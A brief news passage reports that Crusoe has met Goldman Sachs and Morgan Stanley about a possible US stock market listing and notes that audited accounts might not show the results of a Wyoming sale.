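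Crusoe has met Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley about a possible stock market listing, according to HedgeCo Insights, citing Axios. A listing in the United States would require audited accounts, which should show whether the company as a whole makes money. They may not show whether it made or lost money in Wyoming, because the sale could be too small to report separately.
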